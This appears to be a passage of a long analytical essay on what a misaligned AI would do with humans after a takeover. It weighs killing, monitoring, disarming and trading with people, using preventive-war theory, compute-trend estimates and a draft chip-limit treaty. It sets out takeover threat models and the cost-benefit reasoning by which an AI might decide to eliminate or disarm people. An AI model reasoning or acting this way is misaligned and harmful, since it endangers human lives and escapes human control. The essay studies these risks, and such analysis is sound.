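A misaligned AI could also let the Earth's surface become uninhabitable and keep people in shelters. Redwood Research thinks an AI with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might shelter them while it boiled the oceans, because this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take even fewer, if that is possible.

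A shelter would need its own air, water and cooling, and lamps to grow food. If the lamps and plants together turned 1 per cent of the electricity into food, each person would need about 10 kilowatts for food alone, roughly four times the energy the average person now uses for all purposes. Supplying this would be easy for a mature industry but impossible for a forest band.

The AI would also have to find people before it could bring them in. Being hard to find might save a family from a hostile AI, but here it would leave them outside when the AI stopped admitting people.

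### When the danger would arise

Distance from the AI's factories would give no protection against heat or darkness. How long people survived would still depend partly on location. Arctic hunters might survive a warming that killed people in the tropics, and the tropics would stay habitable longer if the Sun dimmed. But a city would be no worse off than a remote camp in the same climate, and it might have more stored food.

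The danger depends on the scale of what an AI builds. Waste heat would probably become deadly only after energy use on Earth had doubled eight to ten times, with most of the energy coming from sources other than ground-level solar power. Heavy use of fossil fuels could do serious damage sooner. Blocked sunlight would become dangerous only if a swarm covered several per cent of the sky around the Sun and left no gap for the Earth. These dangers might never arise if an AI's goals needed only a modest industry and no other AI reached these levels.

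Untargeted harm also depends on the AI not caring enough to prevent it, or not being able to. A researcher at Redwood Research guesses that industrial expansion after an AI takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. These estimates allow for the possibility that the AI would make some effort to keep people alive. Without such an effort, he expects the expansion would kill everyone.

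## Would people be a threat because they could build another AI?

An AI might want nothing from a remote valley, and keep its industry small enough not to change the climate, but still act against the people who live there because they could harm it. They would then be security targets, people a ruler acts against because of the threat they pose, whatever their economic value. Raiders from the hills were security targets for valley kings. It is less clear why people with rifles, or even armies, would threaten an AI that already had effectively all power.

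Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a rival AI, meaning a later powerful AI whose goals conflict with those of the AI already in power. The rival might be a problem for the first AI even if people on their own were not. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart for materials than to make every factory and computer safe against whatever they built next.

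Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Neither version relies on the threat of rival AIs alone. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes the most likely outcome as an AI that uses up the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. But the argument about rivals would still apply to an AI that didn't need those resources. An AI that wanted only to keep a single button pressed would have little use for copper or land, but a rival AI might want the matter the button is made of.

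### A rule for security targets

An AI that reasons this way has a reason to act against a group of people when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the group will build a rival that harms the AI, assuming the AI does nothing. *L* is the loss the rival would cause, and *c* is the least the AI would have to give up for a remedy that prevents this. *p* × *L* is the security gain in the ruler's sum. There is no revenue term, so a group can be in danger even if it owns nothing.

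The rule specifies when the AI should act, and acting need not mean killing people. If taking away a group's computers would remove the danger at a lower cost, *c* would be the cost of taking them away.

In the invented example below, the AI would lose 1 billion units if it had a rival. For the two smallest groups, the remedy that takes the fewest units is a single visit by an idle aircraft, which used 41 units in the earlier example.

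| Group | Chance of building a rival | Expected loss | Cheapest remedy | Does the AI act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City with AI laboratories and data centres | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 10,000 | Yes |
| Town with mains power and some computers | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |
| Village with a few solar panels and phones | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 41 | No |
| Forest band without electricity | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 41 | No |

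The village's safety depends heavily on how much the AI has to lose. If the AI's plans extended to other galaxies, it might estimate the loss as a thousand times larger, and dealing with the village would then be worth 10,000 units. The expected loss from the band would still be only 1 unit. Visiting the band would be worthwhile only if the loss were about 41,000 times as large as in the table, or if the visit took about 1/41,000 of the resources.

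The band would also be in danger if the AI put the band's chance of building a rival at one in 10 million instead of one in a trillion. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and an AI might not be able to either.

### Why a promise might not be enough

People could offer to leave AI alone for good if it spared them, but the AI might not be able to rely on that promise. States have faced a similar problem when one of them was about to become much stronger. A war that a state starts to stop another from gaining power is called a preventive war.

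War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division of the territory or resources that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason he gave is that a rising state can't make a binding promise to be content with its present share. Once it is stronger, it will be able to get more by threatening war, and no higher authority can hold it to the promise.

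Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a short condition for this, which holds when both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present. Suppose that a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and that the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. The declining side does better to attack at once if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance of defeating an AI today, a new AI of their own would raise this to 35 per cent, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the AI attacks now, it can expect 95 per cent of the remaining four-fifths, or 76 per cent of the original total. If it waits, it will have to concede what people could then expect from a war, which is 35 per cent of four-fifths, or 28 per cent. Waiting would leave it with 72 per cent, so it attacks now.

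A lasting peace that gave people 10 per cent and the AI 90 per cent would have been better for everyone. People could expect only 4 per cent from a war today. But once people had their new AI, they could demand 28 per cent, and the first AI would know this when people made their offer.

Neither side in Fearon's model has to be hostile or mistaken about the other. The declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. On this reasoning, an AI might attack people who sincerely meant to leave it alone, because if they became stronger, they would still have a reason to use that strength.

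The condition is easier to meet when war destroys little. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, the other side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys 1 per cent, a rise of just over 1 point is enough. An AI that could defeat a group with hardly any damage would therefore have a reason to act against even a slight increase in the group's power.

Powell finds that a shift in power leads to fighting only if it is both large and fast. When power shifts slowly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms between them, and neither gains by fighting. A new AI could shift power very suddenly, because a half-trained system may threaten nobody but could start copying itself the day its training ends.

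A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up the source of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours gain some too. People could similarly hand over their chips, if they could show that they had handed over all of them.

Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter an enemy indefinitely, but find that the weapons and soldiers cost more over the years than a war to get rid of the enemy would. President Eisenhower considered this in a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State about the Soviet Union. He worried that the expense of staying ready to strike back, if it went on indefinitely, would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". An AI would have to guard against people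 for as long as they existed, so any remedy that involves guarding them has to be judged by the resources it would use over that whole time.

History only partly supports the theory. Fearon says German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army, but he doubts this fear would have caused the war without other problems, such as each side's uncertainty about what the others would fight for. Eisenhower considered the case for attacking the Soviet Union, but the United States did not attack. A coming shift in power gives a state a reason to attack, but other reasons can outweigh it.

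### When AI is the rising power

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the same theory to an earlier stage, when people are still in charge and AI is the rising power. Goldstein argues that people can expect AI systems to grow stronger as companies use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI begins to improve AI. People therefore have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the AI systems, expecting this, have a reason to attack first.

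In Soares's argument, the AI is in the position of a declining power. Although it is far stronger than anyone else, it has the most to lose if someone builds another AI. Goldstein's argument doesn't require a second AI, and he limits it to systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out dramatically stronger systems because theories of war don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. His paper is therefore a better guide to the beginning of a takeover than to what an AI would do with the survivors.

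Some of what he says about bargaining would apply in both periods. He points out that people and AI systems could hardly compromise over whether AI may improve itself, because letting it improve a little would let it become a little more powerful. An AI in power would have the same difficulty compromising with people who asked to do a little AI research for medicine.

Goldstein also thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, which makes war more likely. AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and each side would have reasons to bluff. An AI trying to judge whether people were building a rival would face a similar problem, because a city that was hiding its AI research would also claim to have given it up. A forest band can more easily prove that it isn't training an AI, because anyone who finds it can check that it has no power supply.

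Finally, Goldstein argues that a war between people and AI systems may be harder to limit. Armies sometimes spare civilians or stop at a river because both sides recognise the limit and benefit from it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, so people could not offer to spare these in return for the safety of theirs. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, partly so that both sides would have a border to respect.

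In an ordinary war, a forest band could hope that both sides would treat it as neutral. Without shared limits on how the two sides fight, neutrality would protect it less. Goldstein adds that there may be no equivalent of Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, so distance might not keep the two sides apart. That seems right for attacks over the internet but less convincing for physical attacks, which still depend on fuel and a base within range.

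### Which people could build one

Most people could not build a powerful AI, even with years to try. Building one takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity, large amounts of text and other data, and people who know how to use them.

Building a large AI model depends heavily on industry. The largest training run in 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 40,000 years for a run of that size, and 100,000 chips would need nearly five months. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, together they would draw 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, knows how to build.

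The people who could build a rival AI soon after a takeover would therefore be those around data centres, chip factories and large laboratories, or those who could get back into them. A group without electricity has neither the equipment nor the training, so it would pose almost no threat of this kind for at least the first few years.

Many states' most troublesome enemies were at the frontier instead. Han emperors sent armies deep into the steppe against the Xiongnu, nomads they had little hope of taxing, and other states also launched punitive expeditions against raiders who had nothing worth taking. Those expeditions fit the rule, since losses from the raids exceeded the expense of pursuit, or at least rulers thought so. Raiders could be dangerous without any help from the centre because the steppe supplied their horses and they could make or steal weapons, whereas people living in a remote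 forest could not make AI chips from what grows there.

Raids also gave a state some warning. If horsemen burned a few farms, the king knew who had done it and could respond before they burned many more. An AI might get no such warning of a rival AI, because the first sign of one could be an attack that it was already too late to stop, so it would act on weaker evidence than a king needed.

But acting sooner doesn't necessarily mean acting against more people. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, one of Goldstein's examples of preventive action, and did not bomb the country's villages. Iraq needed the reactor for a weapon, and a few buildings were much easier to destroy than a population.

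Remote people could become targets because of who joined them. Kings had to worry about subjects who ran away to the hills, and after an AI takeover, engineers might flee to a remote valley with a truckload of chips and solar panels. The people already living there would know no more about AI than before, but an AI that found the engineers might not bother to distinguish between the two groups. It could also clear the valley before any engineers arrived, so that nobody could hide there.

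### Eight months on one chip

The computing needed to build an AI of a given ability has been falling because researchers have found better designs and training methods. If this continued for long enough, people might be able to build a powerful AI far from any industrial centre.

If the computing needed for a fixed level of ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in ten years. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then need only about 8.5 × 10²¹, which one modern chip could do in roughly eight months. The chip and its server would use about a kilowatt, which a dozen large solar panels and some batteries could supply in a sunny place.

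Published estimates of how fast computing requirements fall differ, and small differences compound into enormous ones over ten years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the computing needed to recognise images to a fixed standard had halved about every 16 months since 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

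| Halving time | Fall per year | Operations needed after ten years | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 220 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | about 100 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.5 × 10²² | about 14 months |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 8.5 × 10²¹ | about 8 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | about 21 hours |

At the slow end of the estimates, a remote group would still need hundreds of chips to train the system within a year, while at the fast end it could do so overnight on a single chip. These estimates cover a period when research was going well, and there are several reasons to doubt the trend would continue after a takeover.

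The improvements came from thousands of researchers who shared ideas and tested them on large numbers of chips. People in hiding could do very little of that work. An AI might keep finding better methods, but it would have no reason to publish them. If people gained no better methods after the day of the takeover, the training run would still need 5 × 10²⁶ operations ten years later, and people might even forget methods they had once known.

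Some of the past gains may also be unavailable to small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement depends on scale. Newer designs have a large advantage in big training runs and a much smaller one in small runs, so progress for small models, including any trained on a single chip, has been slower than the usual figures suggest.

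People would also need chips. They could keep some existing ones, but these would wear out, and an AI that controlled the factories would decide who got replacements. A group with one ageing chip would lose months of work if the chip failed.

A system with the abilities of a 2025 model also might not threaten an AI that had taken over the world. Companies have already trained models on that scale, and none has taken power. A single chip could run far fewer copies than the 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident.

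All these points make the single-chip rival less likely, but people might not need to train a model at all. Some companies publish finished models that anyone can download, and a group that had kept one on a hard drive would need only enough chips to run it. The danger would depend on how good the best published models had become before the takeover. An AI worried about rivals might therefore care more about the models people had stored than about their ability to train new ones.

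### An AI far ahead

The AI in power could become harder to hurt even if building another AI became much easier. After ten years of growth at Binder's rate, its industry would be about a thousand times larger, and it would probably have improved its own software too. Survivors who built an AI as good as the best one from ten years earlier would at first have only a chip or two to run it on.

Paul Christiano made the main objection to Soares's argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that the danger from people would be negligible for a very powerful AI. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

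Under the rule, these numbers don't imply that such an AI would ignore people. Even if a serious inconvenience meant losing everything, it would be worth using up to a billionth of the AI's resources to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of it. That is still a thousand times what Christiano thinks the first precautions would take. An AI would take those precautions. If it were completely indifferent to people, it would then compare the small remaining risk with the resources it would give up by killing them to remove that risk.

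By Christiano's numbers, the AI would risk very little by leaving people alive. A very slight preference for keeping them alive could outweigh a risk that small, though not a one-in-ten chance of defeat. The same slight preference could outweigh the value of the energy in the biosphere.

His objection is weaker against an AI that has only just taken power or is still trying to. Christiano himself thinks that a weak AI might kill many people, either to carry out threats or because it had no other way to make sure they were harmless. People would then still have the chip factories, the trained engineers and perhaps several other advanced AIs in development. A rival could appear within months, and it would be nearly as capable as the first AI.

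Redwood Research similarly suggests that an AI that had won without gaining total dominance might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people. Its rough guess is that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover and efforts to secure it would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. These figures come from notes that their author describes as low-effort and very speculative.

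One of the main disagreements is about how long this stage would last. Soares suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make any fight over resources short. In 2023, another commenter on his post expected less than six months between the first AI with general human-level ability and superintelligence, and thought it plausible that several competing groups would exist when this happened. If the groups were a few weeks apart, the first AI would have to worry about rivals from the start.

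States might already be fighting over who builds advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory of war to countries racing to build superintelligence, and argues that one is more likely to attack before another succeeds because they can't make binding promises. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. An AI at war with an equal could gain a much larger share of everything by growing a few days faster, so it might take resources people needed to live, even though people were not the threat.

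For an AI in that position, the cost *c* of attacking people would also be high, along with the risk they posed. Its enemies could bomb its data centres or cut off their power, and an attack on one city would warn the others. The AI might therefore wait, or act only against the few places where a rival was most likely to appear. Redwood Research notes that sparing people might help the AI for a while, because it could still need human allies. A forest band would be a low priority because it could neither help the AI as an ally nor build a rival.

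## Would watching, disarming or trading with people be cheaper than killing them?

An AI that regarded a city as a threat would have alternatives to killing the people in it. It could watch them, take away the equipment they would need to build a rival, govern them, or trade with them so that they had something to lose. It could also do nothing if the danger was small enough.

| Course | What it would cost the AI | How it could fail | Danger it would create |
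|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore people | Nothing | Nobody stops a rival | None beyond the original threat |
| Watch them | Sensors and guards for as long as people exist | People hide their work | Little |
| Take away chips and factories | A thorough search, then regular checks | People hide some chips, or rebuild | Owners may fight back |
| Rule through human officials | Rewards for the officials | Officials protect their own people | Officials learn how the AI works |
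| Trade with them | Payments | People have nothing the AI wants | People grow richer and better equipped |
| Kill them | Weapons, a search for survivors and the loss of any useful work | Survivors rebuild | A failed attack starts a war |

The rule for security targets assumed that a remedy would remove the danger completely. Most of these would leave some of it, so the AI would look for the course with the lowest value of

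*c* + *q* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the remedy, *L* is again the loss the AI would suffer, and *q* is the chance of suffering it despite the remedy, including any danger the remedy creates.

The more an AI has to lose, the more it will give up to remove a small risk. Take the town from the earlier example, with *L* at 1 billion units. Suppose that removing its computers takes 200 units and leaves a 1 in 100 million chance of a rival. That chance adds an expected loss of 10 units, for a total of 210. Killing everyone takes 400 units and leaves almost no chance of a rival. The AI loses less by removing the computers, so it does that. But if it had a thousand times as much to lose, the expected loss from a rival would be 10,000 units instead of 10, and it would lose far less by killing everyone.

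An AI that had only just taken power would have to consider what might go wrong in an attack. With *L* back at 1 billion, a one-in-a-million chance that attacking the town would start a war the AI lost would add 1,000 units to the expected loss from killing. Quietly removing the computers would again be better.

### Guards for eight billion people

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them. Monitoring would have to cover everyone, detect any attempt to build a rival and stop it in time, while clever people tried to evade it.

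Soares assumes that people could sometimes get past the AI's sensors, and that doing so once might be enough. He also counts the materials in people's bodies as a gain from killing them, whereas monitoring them would yield nothing.

Carl Shulman, who also studies the effects of advanced AI, replied in the comments that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. He said the guards would use little energy compared with what people's bodies need, and could also run the machinery of a human settlement. The guards would be copies of systems that already protected everything else the AI owned.

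This would not be true with today's computers. A human body uses about 100 watts. If each person had three guards, each running on one modern AI chip that used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the guards would use 45 times as much energy as the person. For eight billion people that comes to 36 terawatts, nearly twice humanity's present energy use. Shulman must have much more efficient computers in mind. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so three guards that efficient would use 60 watts.

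Whether 36 terawatts is a lot depends on the size of the AI's industry. An AI that had just taken over could not supply that much power, but 36 terawatts is only about 0.03 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

Christiano estimates that near-complete security would take much less than a trillionth of a moderately advanced civilisation's resources, but this also depends on scale. A trillionth of what people produce today is about $100 a year. If watching people cost $1 per person per year, the economy would have to be 80 million times larger than today's for the total to be a trillionth of output. That would take about 26 doublings, and most of the growth would have to happen in space, since waste heat would make large parts of the Earth too hot for people after about ten doublings. His estimate may be right for a mature AI, but we can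 infer little from it about the first decade.

Guarding people for ever may sound expensive, as keeping up a deterrent for ever did to Eisenhower. Rapid growth changes the sum. If an AI's industry doubles every year, a unit it gives up next year sets it back only half as much as one it gives up now. Guards that use 1 unit a year therefore cost it

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

units in today's terms, however long the growth lasts. After that, the guards would still use 1 unit a year, but out of a vastly larger income. So on cost alone, killing would be better only if it took less than two years' worth of guarding.

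None of this answers Soares's objection that the guards might fail. Shulman assumes they couldn't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 show how badly monitoring can go wrong. But the people in charge of their test worked much more slowly than the agents, whereas an AI guarding people would work much faster than they could.

Another commenter argued that a superintelligence would have more to fear from the AIs it built next than from any that people could build. If so, it would need reliable ways to check new AIs anyway, and extending those checks to people might take little extra effort.

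### A limit of sixteen chips

An AI might not need to watch everybody, because building a rival takes unusual equipment. People have already planned in some detail how they might stop one another from building one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Soares does.

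The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To find hidden chips, governments would trace sales, inspect sites, look for unusual power use and encourage insiders to report. They would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to help build a superintelligence.

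Sixteen chips working at the rate assumed earlier would need about 2,500 years to match the largest training run of 2025. The limit would therefore stop anyone from secretly repeating a run of that size. It would be less effective against smaller runs, because the same chips could pass 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years without an inspector seeing them.

The chips would use a kilowatt each, or about as much electricity in total as a dozen American homes. That might go unnoticed in a city, but in a remote valley without mains power it would take nearly 200 large solar panels. An AI could spot the panels from the air more easily than the French tax office can spot a swimming pool, so a hidden laboratory would be easier to find there than in a city.

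Scher and colleagues say that the limit would not hold for long if research continued. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the number of chips worth monitoring would fall just as fast, from sixteen to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to check ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible, and they think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

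A single discovery could also make the danger arrive sooner, without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is as much as two years of normal progress. A method that didn't use deep learning might need very few chips. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, governments would also have to control who could run it, which would require much more intrusive checks.

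No government has tried any of this, so the draft gives only a rough idea of the effort required. An AI in power would have an easier job in some ways. Much of the treaty's complexity comes from governments that distrust one another and want to keep using the AI they already have. An AI could take every chip and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that had lost both might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the AI checked every large building and power line once a year, it would have about ten chances to notice the rebuilding. It could still miss a few chips and a trained model hidden in a cellar, and it might be less willing than the governments to accept that risk.

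The AI could also leave the searching to human officials, much as Rome let kings it had appointed rule some peoples. Officials would know which of their neighbours had worked with computers, but they might hide them.

Disarming people could kill a great many of them if the AI did it carelessly. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI could just destroy all human technology, because eight billion people living like cavemen would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter also admitted that most of those people need a global supply chain to stay alive. An indifferent AI would choose whichever method took fewer resources, and cutting the power to a city might take fewer than searching every home in it. A forest band that got nothing from the city would hardly be affected, so in this case its remoteness would protect it.

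### Hot dogs, buns and land

People might hope that an AI would gain more from trading with them than from killing them. Economists have long known that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
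|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Without trade, it needs 26 hours to make 30 of each, and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, which economists call a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

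Yudkowsky gives this example to argue that trade won't save anyone. The arithmetic assumes that Sylvania's workers go on living in their own country, and it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes the land. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they could often gain more by taking the land, because what people produced there wasn't necessarily worth as much to the Europeans as the land itself. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate.

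These are two separate problems, and both could arise in one valley. Suppose the people there can make goods worth 3 units a year to an AI, and solar panels on their fields would yield 5. Trade can't bring the AI more than 3, so it does better to take the fields if that costs it less than 2. Now suppose the AI leaves the fields alone, but they fail and the people have to buy food from it. If a year's food costs 4 units to produce, nobody can earn enough to live on, because the AI will never pay more than 3 for the work.

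For trade to protect people, they would also have to be the cheapest supplier of something the AI wanted. Yudkowsky compares them to someone trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault were willing to pay that much, he could buy one elsewhere for far less.

### Peace after 1,667 deals

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about trade. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability, at a time when people still make and enforce the laws. Those laws now treat an AI as its company's property. If the AI has goals of its own, the company will want to delete or retrain it, and the police would side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack people before that happens, and people have a reason to shut it down before it can.

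They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. In each cell below, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

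If the AI leaves people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for people in either case, and the same is true for the AI. Each ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty would not prevent this, because after a successful attack the loser would have no court left to enforce it.

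Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, even though they can't enforce peace. In their model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep making bargains until one attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful attack.

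The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would, in general, only mean that it took more bargains. But that is true only up to a point. If each bargain is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A side that valued each bargain 0.1 per cent less than the one before would get at most 3,000 from trade, even if the trade lasted for ever.

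An AI that could double its industry every year would have good reason to value early gains more than later ones. If it made one bargain a day with people, endless trade would be worth less than 1,600 to it, so it would attack. Four bargains a day would raise that value to more than 6,000, making trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein say their payoffs are only illustrative, but with numbers like these, how much people can sell each day matters more than how many years they can keep selling.

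Peace would also require trust. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If future trade is worth 6,000, a side should attack if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. At 15,000, it should attack only if it thinks that chance is above about 91 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing an AI that people meant to cooperate.

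They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a mix of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about groups that live side by side and can hurt each other, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could do without people.

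Salib and Goldstein accept that limit. Their argument holds only if the AI could still lose a war, or at least lose a lot by fighting one, and still has a use for human work or property. If it had a use only for their property, people would be protected only until they had sold it.

They think human work could stay valuable for a long time, depending on what the AI is short of. Suppose an AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it has too few chips. Every hour its chips spend guiding a repair robot is an hour not spent looking for primes, so it would rather pay a person to do the repairs. People don't need AI chips to live, and it could pay them with something it produces easily, such as a vaccine formula. But if the AI is short of energy, people are competing with it, because they need energy for food and warmth. It would then do better to keep all the energy and let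 them die.

An AI expanding its industry would probably be short of energy, land and materials, all of which people use. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors and run short of chips instead. That could happen, but people would have to survive until the reactors were running.

After a takeover, the AI would also control the courts. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their software and the computers they need, and it discusses why a superintelligence would keep that bargain once it had those rights. Part of its answer is that AI systems would want protection from one another as well as from people. A world with several AIs might therefore keep some property law, but the AIs could easily agree to exclude people from it.

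### While the AI still needs workers

An AI that couldn't maintain its own machines would need people whatever the law said. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this argument in a post against Yudkowsky's suggestion that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. If that happened today, the AI would probably stop working too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge needed to run it is in engineers' heads.

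The AI might believe that it could learn all this work, but unless it had tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills. People would have a fair chance of noticing the tests, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than lying about its goals. In the meantime, it could persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different countries.

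A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it exaggerated these difficulties because it was written without trying to work out how the AI could solve them. For example, an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest might make six years' supply last sixty, if the chips kept well. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, since many power stations would stop within weeks without fuel deliveries.

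People's usefulness would protect them only until robots could do the work and the AI had confirmed that they could. Even before then, it would not protect everyone. The AI would need chip engineers, electricians and miners, along with the farmers and doctors who kept them alive. Kings who were short of labour raided the hills because almost anyone they caught could plant rice, but an AI would want people who already knew how to repair a transformer or a chip-making machine, and few of them live in remote valleys.

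Many of those engineers would also be among the people most able to build a rival, so the AI would have to keep them alive and watch them closely. Once robots could replace them, the engineers would lose their protection but still know how to build an AI.

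## If sparing people costs almost nothing, would an AI do it?

Kings left hill peoples alone because ruling them was expensive. An AI with a mature industry could reach almost anyone easily, so remoteness would no longer protect people. But the AI would also have so many resources that it would lose very little by leaving remote people alone, and they might survive for that reason. A valley that yields 5 units of resources matters to an AI with 1,000 units but hardly matters to one with a trillion.

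The AI would still need a motive to spare people, and an indifferent AI has none. The argument is therefore mostly about whether an AI that took power would be indifferent to people or would care about them very slightly.

### $77 from a $170 billion fortune

Yudkowsky worked out a price for sparing the Earth in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and asked how much energy it would lose by letting through the light that now reaches the Earth. If the Earth has radius *r* and lies at distance *d* from the Sun, its share of the Sun's light is

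*r*² / (4*d*²)

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion, given its radius of 6,400 km and its distance of 150 million km from the Sun. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77.18.

The calculation is a reply to people who think superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would pay that much for something he wanted, but so would many people with far less money. Giving money away at random wouldn't help the stranger either, because Arnault would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and he could spend the money on many more things than that.

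The AI's actual loss could be larger. A gap that let people see the Sun's whole disc would take up about one part in 70,000 of a sphere at Mercury's distance. If the AI lost all the light that went through the gap, that would be equivalent to Arnault giving up about $2.4 million.

Arnault does give money away. In 2019 his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. Yudkowsky claims only that Arnault won't pay for a goal he has no interest in. One reader also thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. That might well move a human billionaire, but an indifferent AI would not care who had the sunlight first.

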